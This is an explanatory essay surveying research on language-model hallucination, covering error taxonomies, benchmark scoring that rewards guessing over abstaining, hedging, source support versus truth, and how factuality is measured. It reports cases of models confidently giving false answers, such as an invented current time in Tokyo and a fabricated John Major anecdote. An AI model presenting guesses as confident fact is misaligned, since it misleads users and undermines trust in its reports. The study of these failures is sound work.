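Kim and colleagues use the confident-error definition to sort wrong answers by whether rewording the question helps. If some rewording gets the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from experiments in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and answered "two", although they knew it was Noah. If the model stays confidently wrong however the question is reworded, they call the error a confabulation, a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap.

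Formally, they start with a question $Q$, an original prompt $c_0$, and a set of test conditions $\mathcal V(Q)$. The conditions combine paraphrases, instructions such as "Output only the answer", and settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens. None may add hints. If the model answers $c_0$ correctly, the question is labeled as no hallucination. Otherwise it gets one of three labels, which take $c_0$ and all the test conditions into account:

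- Semantic illusion (SI): at least one condition produces a correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty (UNK): no condition produces a correct answer, and at least one produces an expression of doubt.
- Confabulation (CF): every condition produces a confident wrong answer.

SI and CF count as hallucinations, but UNK doesn't. The labels mostly stop changing after about ten paraphrases, though Kim and colleagues tested up to 30.

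One right answer is weak evidence that a model has the knowledge. On a typical SI question, the two models tested answered only 17% and 13% of the wordings correctly. A model that guesses independently each time, with a 10% chance of being right, will give at least one right answer in 30 attempts with probability $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%, and the question will be labeled SI. This matters less for questions with many possible answers, such as birthdays.

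Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 32 defined the word as confident error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as unfaithfulness to a source, and 4 as inconsistency within a response. These categories are rough. For example, they put *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues took care in that paper to separate hallucination from factuality.

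They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. When asked which features matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it.

### What 14 methods detected and corrected

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and other short factual questions. They labeled the questions twice, the second time with an added instruction inviting the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows how the labels changed and the average results for methods that use estimates of the model's uncertainty.

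| | CF | SI | UNK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of missed questions, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of missed questions, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Hallucination score (0 to 1), no invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination score (0 to 1), with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Not detected, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Not detected, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
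| Corrected once detected, no invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected once detected, with invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The clearest result is in the bottom rows, where the methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but almost no confabulations. Across all 14 methods, only those that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. The differences in detection are less certain because results varied widely between methods.

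The best signal depended on the type of error. Verbal expressions of doubt were best for detecting UNK. Methods that compared several answers for consistency corrected more semantic illusions than any other method. The model's internal activity gave the best uncertainty signals for confabulations, whose wording shows no sign of the error.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, since UNK questions get the highest hallucination scores. They consider this a failure because their definition of hallucination excludes UNK. But their labels make this conclusion doubtful.

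### Confident falsehoods that escape the label

The labels apply to questions, and one expression of doubt is enough to change a question's label. Suppose the model confidently gives the wrong year, 1932, when asked the original question about the bridge. It gives the same answer to every rewording except one, where it answers "I don't know". No condition produced the right year and one produced doubt, so the label is UNK. The person who typed the original question received a confident false answer, but under Definition 1 it isn't a hallucination.

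Conversely, an honest refusal can count as a hallucination, although the user received no false claim. If the model answers "I don't know" to the original question but correctly answers "1933" to one rewording, the label is SI.

The hallucination label probably often misses confident falsehoods. Adding the invitation raised the UNK share from 2% to 32%. Extra conditions can't undo a right answer, so no question can move from SI to UNK. Nearly all the new UNK questions must therefore have been confabulations, where the model had already given confident falsehoods in response to the original prompt and every variant without the invitation. The share of missed questions labeled as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%, even though those original answers stayed the same.

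The detection methods received only the original prompt. When they flagged one of these relabeled questions, the answer was usually confident and wrong, so a hallucination detector should have flagged it. Without the invitation this problem is smaller, but UNK then covers only 2% of the missed questions. A simple fix would be to judge the original answer first and count it as a hallucination if it is wrong and expresses no doubt. The rewordings would then be used only to sort hallucinations into semantic illusions and confabulations.

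### Why error-free data still produces errors

Kim and colleagues classify errors after they occur. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues explain why models make them, starting with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no errors.

They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $\mathcal V$ (no relation to Kim and colleagues' test conditions), and ones that contain an error, $\mathcal E$. Then they imagine a test called "Is It Valid?", in which half the items are valid texts drawn as in training and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. If it assigns a text a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, count that as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misclassifies and $\text{err}$ the probability that it generates an error when producing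 text. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid with how often such texts really occur. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were large, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

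A person whose birthday is missing from the training data has one valid date and 364 erroneous ones. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of $1/365$. This is just below the threshold of $1/364$, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. No date exceeds the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of $364/365$.

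The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear over and over.

Including "I don't know" in the training text doesn't eliminate hallucinations, because a model that imitates the text will give dates about as often as the text does, even for people whose birthdays it never saw. This applies only to models that match their training text closely. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make an error. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable for every model.

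Language models can make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because language models process tokens instead of letters. A related model spelled the word out and counted correctly. Invented references may also come from a poor fit between model and task, since real publications are usually mentioned many times.

### Why tests reward guessing

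Later training could teach models to abstain, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know". As with the birthday question, a guess can't score less than an abstention and might score more, however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

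On a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers instructed both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

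Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. So a model that maximizes its score answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

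### One hundred questions

Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers everything, B answers half, and C always replies "I don't know".

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | $60 - 3 \times 40 = -60$ |
| B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | $45 - 3 \times 5 = 30$ |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | $0$ |

A has the highest accuracy, C has the fewest errors, and B has the highest score once the penalty is applied. C never hallucinates because it refuses all 100 questions, and a refusal makes no claim about the subject, so C also tells the user nothing true about it.

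B doesn't always score higher under this penalty. Suppose B is A with abstention added. On the 50 questions that B skips, A gets 15 right and 35 wrong, or 30%. A therefore outscores B when $t$ is below 0.3, as it might be in a pub quiz. B is right on 90% of the questions it answers, so C outscores B when $t$ is above 0.9. Someone checking the load limit of an elevator might reasonably prefer C, because a refusal at least leads them to look elsewhere.

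Models often abstain too little, even when told the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time.

As a simple check, the software gave the model the same question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. With ordinary grading, this check lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 per question.

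*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models and found that abstaining more often isn't the same as following the threshold rule. With the threshold at 0.75, every version scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stakes by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

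Developers can also reward models for abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

### Whether hedging makes falsehood cheap

Two more models, D and E, give the same answers as A but hedge. D marks as uncertain its answers to the 50 questions that B skips, and E puts "I may be wrong" in front of every answer. If only confident errors are hallucinations, A has 40, B and D have 5 each, and E has none, even though E gives the same 40 wrong answers as A. Under this definition, a developer could apparently eliminate hallucination by adding one phrase to every output.

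Defenders of the narrower definition can reply that a hedged sentence makes a different claim from an unhedged one. Let $p$ again be the proposition that the bridge opened in 1932, and let $K$ be the set of worlds compatible with the speaker's information. "The bridge opened in 1932" is true if $w^* \in p$. On a common analysis, "The bridge may have opened in 1932" is true if $K \cap p \neq \varnothing$, meaning that the speaker's information doesn't rule out 1932. If the bridge opened in 1933, the unhedged sentence is false, but the hedged one can still be true.

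A hedge can also be false, as when a model says "I'm unsure about the year" but would give the same year every time. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that uniform hedging carries no information and that each hedge should reflect the model's state for that particular answer. On this view, a hedge is true if it faithfully expresses the model's uncertainty. E's "I may be wrong" is harder to fault because it is true of nearly any answer, but this also means it gives the reader almost no information.

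Defenders of this reply don't always accept that if a hedged wrong answer isn't a false claim about the bridge, then a hedged right answer isn't a true claim about it either. D's 35 hedged errors and 15 hedged right answers therefore have to be treated alike. Yona and colleagues come close to treating them differently when they describe hedging as preserving correct answers while turning errors into hypotheses. It would be more consistent to call all 50 answers hypotheses, 30% of which are right.

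Evaluators can still make careless hedging costly by asking for a number. Suppose a model states confidence $q$ in an answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rescale the earlier scoring rule so that a right answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0. Then average the score over every threshold from 0 to 1, counting the model as answering whenever $t < q$:

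$$\int_0^q y\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt \;=\; qy + \frac{1-q^2}{2}.$$

If the answer has probability $r$ of being right, the expected score is highest when $q = r$, so the best strategy is to report an honest number. Moon notes this link between penalties for errors and what statisticians call proper scoring rules.

| Model | Stated confidence | Total for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 90% on half, 30% on half | 72.5 |
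| B | 100% on half, abstains on half | 70 |
| E | 60% on everything | 68 |
| A | 100% on everything | 60 |
| C | Abstains on everything | 50 |

D and E give identical answers, and both are perfectly calibrated. D scores higher because its hedges help the reader tell better answers from worse ones.

No scoring rule can make readers pay attention to a hedge. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, so withholding an answer may be better. This is also the best defense of their remark about a model that hallucinates constantly at 0% confidence. A model that gives 0% confidence to the bridge having opened in 1932 is literally denying that it did, and the denial is true. Only a reader who ignores the percentage would be misled. Similarly, if Air Canada's chatbot had added that it wasn't sure about refunds, Moffatt might have opened the linked page before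 booking, but a customer who ignored the warning would have lost the same money.

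## When support makes truth likely

A reader who can't tell from a model's tone whether to believe an answer may look at its sources instead. This is often reasonable, because of a simple valid argument:

1. The source implies the claim.
2. What the source states on this point is true.
3. Therefore, the claim is true.

Let $e$ be the set of possible worlds where the relevant statement in the source is true, and $c$ the set where the claim is true. If every world in $e$ is also in $c$, and the actual world $w^*$ is in $e$, then $w^*$ is in $c$. So the claim is true if this statement is true, even if the rest of the source is full of mistakes.

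A check for support establishes only that the source implies the claim. It can't establish that the source is right, because someone can do the check without knowing anything about the actual world. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, have made claims their sources didn't support and have also relied on false sources. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes an example of the second error. The podcast host Thomas Germain published a page about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship and put himself at the top. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his win, which the false page supported.

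Someone else asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google linked to the organization's website, which correctly lists Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Take a large batch of claims. Let $s$ be the share that sources support, $r$ the share of supported claims that are true, and $u$ the share of unsupported claims that are true. The expected share of true claims is then

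$$s\,r + (1-s)\,u.$$

The table uses invented numbers.

| Output | $s$ | $r$ | $u$ | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fairly good source | 1 | 0.9 | – | 90% |
| Mixes an excellent source with additions | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 91.2% |
| Repeats the excellent source only | 1 | 0.99 | – | 99% |
| Repeats an outdated source | 1 | 0.5 | – | 50% |
| Relies mostly on good background knowledge | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 82% |

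The output with additions is less faithful than the one that repeats a fairly good source, but slightly more of it is true because its source is better. The additions are right only 60% of the time, and dropping them would make 99% of the output true. The formula can be rewritten as $u + s(r-u)$, so if $r$ and $u$ stay fixed, more support means more truth when $r$ is larger than $u$, and less truth when $r$ is smaller.

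In the 2020 study of BBC summaries, $u$ was below 0.1, so sticking to the article was a very good policy. A 2021 study found that about half of the unsupported names and other entities in BART's summaries were true. With FaithEval's fabricated science passages, $r$ was zero, although GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly without the passages.

Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the New York Times's request by putting questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to Google Search. In early 2026, 91% of the overviews it could assess contained the correct answer. That 91% consisted of 39% whose cited sources supported every claim and 52% whose sources did not fully support them.

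Oumi didn't report how many of the wrong answers had full support, but the figures limit the possible values of $r$ and $u$ for whole overviews. If none of the wrong answers had full support, $u$ was 52 out of 61, or 85%. If all of them did, $u$ was 100% and $r$ was 39 out of 48, or 81%. So at least 85% of the overviews without full support answered the question correctly.

This is partly because Oumi checked whether only the answer to the question was correct, but whether everything in the overview was supported. An overview with a correct answer therefore counted as unsupported if it contained one unsupported detail. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages Google cited, and Google's model may have used others.

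Between October 2025 and February 2026, Google upgraded the system from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald, but the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the benchmark contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. But mistakes in the answer key should affect both months about equally, so they don't easily explain why accuracy rose while full support became less common among correct answers.

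### From single claims to whole answers

Most answers contain several claims. If an answer has 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. For a 90% chance of a fully correct answer, each claim would need to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

Claims in the same answer are seldom independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it will probably get the birthplace, degree and employer all wrong. Claims from one page also tend to share its faults. This affects how many answers are entirely true, even when average accuracy is fixed. If each answer contains 20 claims and 90% of claims are true on average, the share of entirely true answers can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if each answer repeats a source that is either right about everything or wrong about everything, and 0% if every answer contains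 exactly two false claims. The expected number of false claims per answer is two in either case.

### Why training text doesn't guarantee truth

Developers might hope that a model could learn which claims are true from its training text alone. Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, argues that nothing guarantees this. Given a body of text $C$ and a prompt $P$, a simplified model outputs the string to which it assigns the highest probability:

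$$\hat y = \arg\max_x \hat f(x \mid C, P).$$

The formula has no term for whether $x$ is true. Two worlds could contain the same documents, most of which give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, even though it opened in 1932 in one world and 1933 in the other. The same training on those documents would produce the same model, which would give the same answer in both worlds and be wrong in one of them. Bouyamourn calls truth an "unidentified nuisance parameter", a term from statistics for a quantity that matters to the result but that the data don't determine.

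Training a model only on true sentences doesn't guarantee true outputs, as Mácha argues and Kalai and colleagues also argue. A model trained on "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The tunnel opened in 1951" could produce "The bridge opened in 1951". That sentence isn't synonymous with either training sentence, so their truth doesn't guarantee that it is true.

The proof shows only that text can't guarantee truth, so text may still contain a lot of information about it. The proof holds the documents fixed while the facts vary, but if the bridge had opened a year later, the newspapers would probably have reported a different date. Historians who work from documents are in the same position as the model, since all their documents could exist in a possible world with a different past. Bouyamourn acknowledges that the result means hallucination is always possible, not that it always happens.

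### Evidential closure

Bouyamourn's remedy is evidential closure, which requires every model output to be in a set of evidence or synonymous with something in it. The Learn-Babble-Prune procedure enforces this. First the software collects the evidence, for example by copying an online encyclopedia, and learns paraphrases of its sentences. The model then generates a candidate answer. If the answer is among the evidence or its paraphrases, the software prints it. Otherwise, it prints "I don't know". A version for images uses a vision model to turn pictures into sentences that serve as evidence.

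Closure sets $s$ to 1, so the share of true claims becomes $r$. In Bouyamourn's terms, closure makes a model faithful but not necessarily factual. The procedure cannot detect misleading evidence, so it repeats the encyclopedia's mistakes. Bouyamourn also notes that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence in some fields.

Closure can also block a lot of true output. Anything missing from the encyclopedia becomes "I don't know", however well the model has learned it. Like Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's condition, a strict version of the procedure would reject "in the 1930s" when the encyclopedia gives 1932. The software must also recognize synonyms accurately, without treating "1923" and "1932" as synonyms because they look alike. Bouyamourn offers the procedure as a conceptual contribution and reports no experiments with it.

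### Inherited and live answerability

Evidence also goes out of date, so a system needs some way for new facts to change its output. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that having meaningful words doesn't provide one. Izzy, who knows the world only through a text screen, may refer to Peano, but only what appears on the screen can correct him.

Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws the output. The system's boundaries depend on the task. It includes the model and any documents, instruments, software or human reviewers that can still influence the result.

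A laboratory might produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with a calibrated instrument, keeping logs and running standard samples to catch errors. A model with no access to the sample might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in lab reports. The sentence has the same truth condition in both cases. But if the sample had contained 5 mg, the instrument would probably have given a different reading, while the difference would not have affected the model's output.

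The model's sentence may still benefit from corrections people made long ago. Scientists measured things, found mistakes and revised their reports, and the model learned from the revised text. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, or inherited constraint. It exists only if the corrections were aimed at the truth and their effects survived training. Propaganda also leaves patterns in text, but propagandists may have revised it to persuade people rather than to make it accurate.

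Live answerability requires a current route from the fact to the output. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a case without one. In October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. Until the user challenged this answer, the model did not acknowledge that it couldn't know the time. Training text includes information about Tokyo's time zone, but it could not supply the time when the question arrived. Access to a clock would have fixed this without changing what "Tokyo" means.

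### Corrective control

A live route isn't enough to correct errors. Reynolds uses "corrective control" for the capacity to detect and repair a fresh mismatch, and gives five requirements:

- Changes in the relevant fact reach the system.
- The system can register a mismatch.
- The check doesn't just repeat the original error.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- The system can improve its output in time.

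A system can detect an error without being able to correct it. Suppose a monitor compares a thermometer with a separate standard and correctly reports that the thermometer has drifted. If the staff ignore every alert, the thermometer stays wrong.

The requirement of independence matters a great deal for support. Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, for both kinds of answer, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they agree, their shared answer is right with probability

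$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 98.8\%.$$

If one source copied the other, their agreement adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 90%. Zhu and colleagues' checking agent had this problem, because it searched the same contaminated results as the agent it was checking.

Training can involve corrective control that the finished model lacks. When developers reward a model for programs that pass tests or proofs that a checker accepts, errors change the model, and it becomes more reliable. After training, the checker no longer affects the model's answers unless someone reconnects it. Reynolds's example is a model that has learned arithmetic this way but still can't tell whether today's figure is right.

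### Which tools should help with which tasks

If models make errors because they lack routes to the facts, adding a route should help mainly with tasks that need it. The table summarizes some of Reynolds's predictions of this kind.

| Addition | Should help with | Should do less for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several of the model's own answers | Inconsistency | Facts missing from all the answers |
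| Retrieving documents | Recent or well-documented facts | Questions that need a measurement or experiment |
| Running code, with the results guiding revision | Errors that running the code reveals | Errors that the tests don't cover |
| Adding images | Recognizing what is visible | Calibrated measurement |
| Training on human ratings | Conversational style | Facts that the raters have no means of checking |

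Reynolds proposes a test with two sets of medical questions. One set asks for recommendations that appear in clinical guidelines, and the other depends on a particular patient's current measurements. Retrieval should mainly help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool should mainly help with the patient questions. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against the account. Another proposed test compares two checkers that have the same information and are equally accurate on their own. One is closely related to the model, and the other was trained separately by other developers. The checker that repeats fewer of the model's mistakes should correct more of them.

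Reynolds hasn't run these tests on real systems. So far there are only simulations of how the analysis would work, and one of them has the predicted advantage built in. Reynolds states that simulated data can't confirm the account.

Some existing results fit the predictions, although nobody designed the experiments to test them. For example, in Kim and colleagues' study, comparing several answers corrected some semantic illusions but hardly any confabulations. Web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 with *HalluHard*'s research questions but not its programming questions.

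The simpler theory that models do better when they receive relevant information explains these results just as well. Reynolds concedes that even the medical test wouldn't rule out that theory. To justify its extra complexity, the account would have to predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than a measure of the information supplied. Nobody has shown yet that it does.

### True by accident

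Suppose a model correctly answers that the bridge opened in 1933, but cites a history of the bridge that doesn't exist. The citation gives no reason to believe the date.

Philosophers traditionally analyzed knowledge as justified true belief, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies these three conditions to language models. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that meeting all three conditions isn't enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) counts it as knowledge, but only at the weakest of five levels.

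The model's reader is closer to Smith's position than the model itself. Smith had real evidence, whereas the model invented its citation, and it is debatable whether a model has beliefs at all. *From Evidence to Belief* investigates this using a model's confidence, which was high when the evidence was correct and relevant but low when it was irrelevant. A reader who has checked many of the system's citations and found them sound has good reason to trust this one. Their belief about the bridge is then justified and true, even though the cited book doesn't exist.

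A fully supported output can also be true by accident. Suppose that Germain happened to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google's ranking would then have been true and supported by his page, even though he made up its contents. The argument from support to truth would be sound for the ranking, but the page would still be no evidence for it. Support gives a good reason for belief only when the source has some connection to the facts.

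*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) extends the comparison with epistemic luck to actions. In one task, models had to improve a compiler's settings but could observe little of what determined the results. They often made changes that worked but explained them wrongly, and successful changes were 31 percentage points more common than correct explanations. In the other task, they tuned the settings for training another model and could observe much more. There, correct explanations were 30 points more common than successful changes. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have used coherence to tell which were right. With only two tasks, it is hard to know how general this pattern is.

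For someone who only needs the year the bridge opened, an accidentally correct answer is as useful as any other correct answer. But it gives little reason to expect the model's next answer to be correct. A model that picked a time in Tokyo at random would be right to the minute once in 1,440 attempts on average, so one correct answer would be no reason to rely on it.

### The "bullshit" argument

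In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot is "bullshitting even when it says true things". They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning what people say without caring whether it is true. They argue that the term fits because a chatbot predicts humanlike text and nothing in this process checks whether the text is true.

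"ChatGPT is bullshit" objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a normally reliable connection to the world has failed, as Macbeth's eyesight does when he sees a dagger that isn't there. According to the paper, a chatbot's false answers come from the same process as its true ones, and that process was never designed to represent the world.

Fisher (2024) agrees that models can bullshit but argues that they don't have to. Being indifferent may require a mind, so Fisher proposes a definition that doesn't depend on one: a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without having assessed whether its answer is true. Ordinary next-word prediction fits this definition, but a system that checks a draft against outside sources, or passes on something it has retrieved, does not.

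Fisher illustrates the difference with a question about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, an event Fisher had never heard of. In October 2023, ChatGPT described it in detail, including the photographers and Major's good-natured smile. A month later, it answered that it knew of no such incident. Fisher first took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, but other users could still get false stories from similar prompts.

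Reynolds disagrees with Hicks, Humphries and Slater about what is missing, arguing that the relevant facts have no route into the output and that the solution is "a route, not a better attitude". This seems right, because indifference doesn't make truth accidental. A thermometer has no concern for the temperature, but its reading changes when the temperature does. When a model looks up a train time or runs a calculation, its output can depend on the facts in a similar way, whatever its attitude.

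Training for accuracy also weakens the argument, though less directly. If developers reward correct answers, the truth of an answer affects whether the model learns to give it, even without a later check. This effect depends on what they reward. *The Polite Liar* cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to physicians' answers for their quality and empathy, although nobody had separately assessed whether the answers were accurate. Training on such preferences could make a model more pleasant without making it more truthful.

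Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that earlier replies to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, including Fisher's, don't fully answer them on their own terms. Routledge finds the broader aims of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's critique incoherent and thinks the word "bullshit" undermines efforts in education to reduce the harm language models can do.

Even if Fisher's definition is right, a model that doesn't bullshit can still output falsehoods. Fisher points out that the sources it checks may be wrong, and don't even have to be good ones. A model could also avoid bullshitting by assessing every answer and releasing only those it judged false. If its judgments were accurate, nothing it released would be true.

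## How factuality and support are measured

To measure how often a model's outputs are supported or true, evaluators usually split each output into claims, choose a reference, judge each claim against it, and combine the judgments into a score.

Suppose a user pastes in a leaflet about a bridge and asks for a description. The model answers: "The bridge opened in 1932. It is 503 meters long and has six lanes. Ana Ruiz designed it, and 80,000 vehicles cross it every day." The bridge actually opened in 1933, and engineers recently widened it from six lanes to eight. The other three claims are true.

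| Claim | Leaflet | Encyclopedia | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1932 | Supports it | Supports it | False |
| 503 meters long | Doesn't mention it | Supports it | True |
| Six lanes | Supports it | Supports it | False |
| Designed by Ana Ruiz | Doesn't mention it | Supports it | True |
| 80,000 vehicles a day | Contradicts it | Doesn't mention it | True |
| Hallucination rate | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% |

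In the first two columns, a claim counts as a hallucination if the reference doesn't support it, and in the last column, if it is false. The same answer gets three different rates, and the verdicts on individual claims differ even more. The leaflet supports both false claims, and every claim it doesn't support is true. If only claims that contradict the reference counted, the rate would be 20% for the leaflet and zero for the encyclopedia.

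### Splitting an answer into claims

Older automatic measures skip the first step and compare whole texts. ROUGE, for example, counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1933" share four of their five words, so they get a high ROUGE score even though they can't both be true. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) cites several studies in which such measures correlated poorly with human judgments of factual correctness.

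Splitting avoids this problem, but splitting software can change what a claim means. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) instructs a model to turn questions and answers into statements. One of its examples turns a question about the religion of James VI and I, one king who ruled both Scotland and England, into "James VI and I confess protestantism". The plural verb wrongly implies that he was two people. A splitter can also drop an attribution such as "according to the entry", which can turn a true claim into a false one. Malin and colleagues add that extraction may not properly capture complex or nuanced information.

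The rate also depends on how many claims the splitter extracts. If it also extracts "there is a bridge", which the leaflet supports, the share of claims the leaflet doesn't support falls from 60% to 50%. A model can therefore improve its score by padding an answer with obvious truths.

### Errors in the reference

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much a reference can affect results. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. Many of the removed questions were near-duplicates. For example, 119 questions in the original set asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded.

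They compared the official answers to the remaining 1,218 questions with other sources. They then removed about 12% of the questions: 101 that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer, and 44 for which the sources gave numbers more than 5% apart. They also replaced many exact numbers with acceptable ranges. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, with no change to the model.

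The ranges are sensible, but they allow a false answer to be graded as correct. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The official answer is 2,111,578, and the new rule accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. If the official figure is right, an answer of 2,111,532 is strictly false, but it now counts as correct.

### Errors by annotators and model judges

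Even experts disagree about whether a source supports a claim. For the final version of FaithBench, 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labeled 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 75 passages. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from ones with unwanted hallucinations. It was lower when they also had to distinguish the benign cases (0.679) or the questionable ones (0.582).

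Bao and colleagues then tested automatic detectors against the human labels. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it catches and the share of acceptable summaries it passes. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o, which splits the summary into claims | 62.3% |
| o1-mini with a simple prompt | 61.2% |
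| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1, from the software company Vectara | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt from FACTS Grounding | 52.2% |

For nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector labeled consistent. These results make detectors look worse than they usually are, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. The judges are also old.

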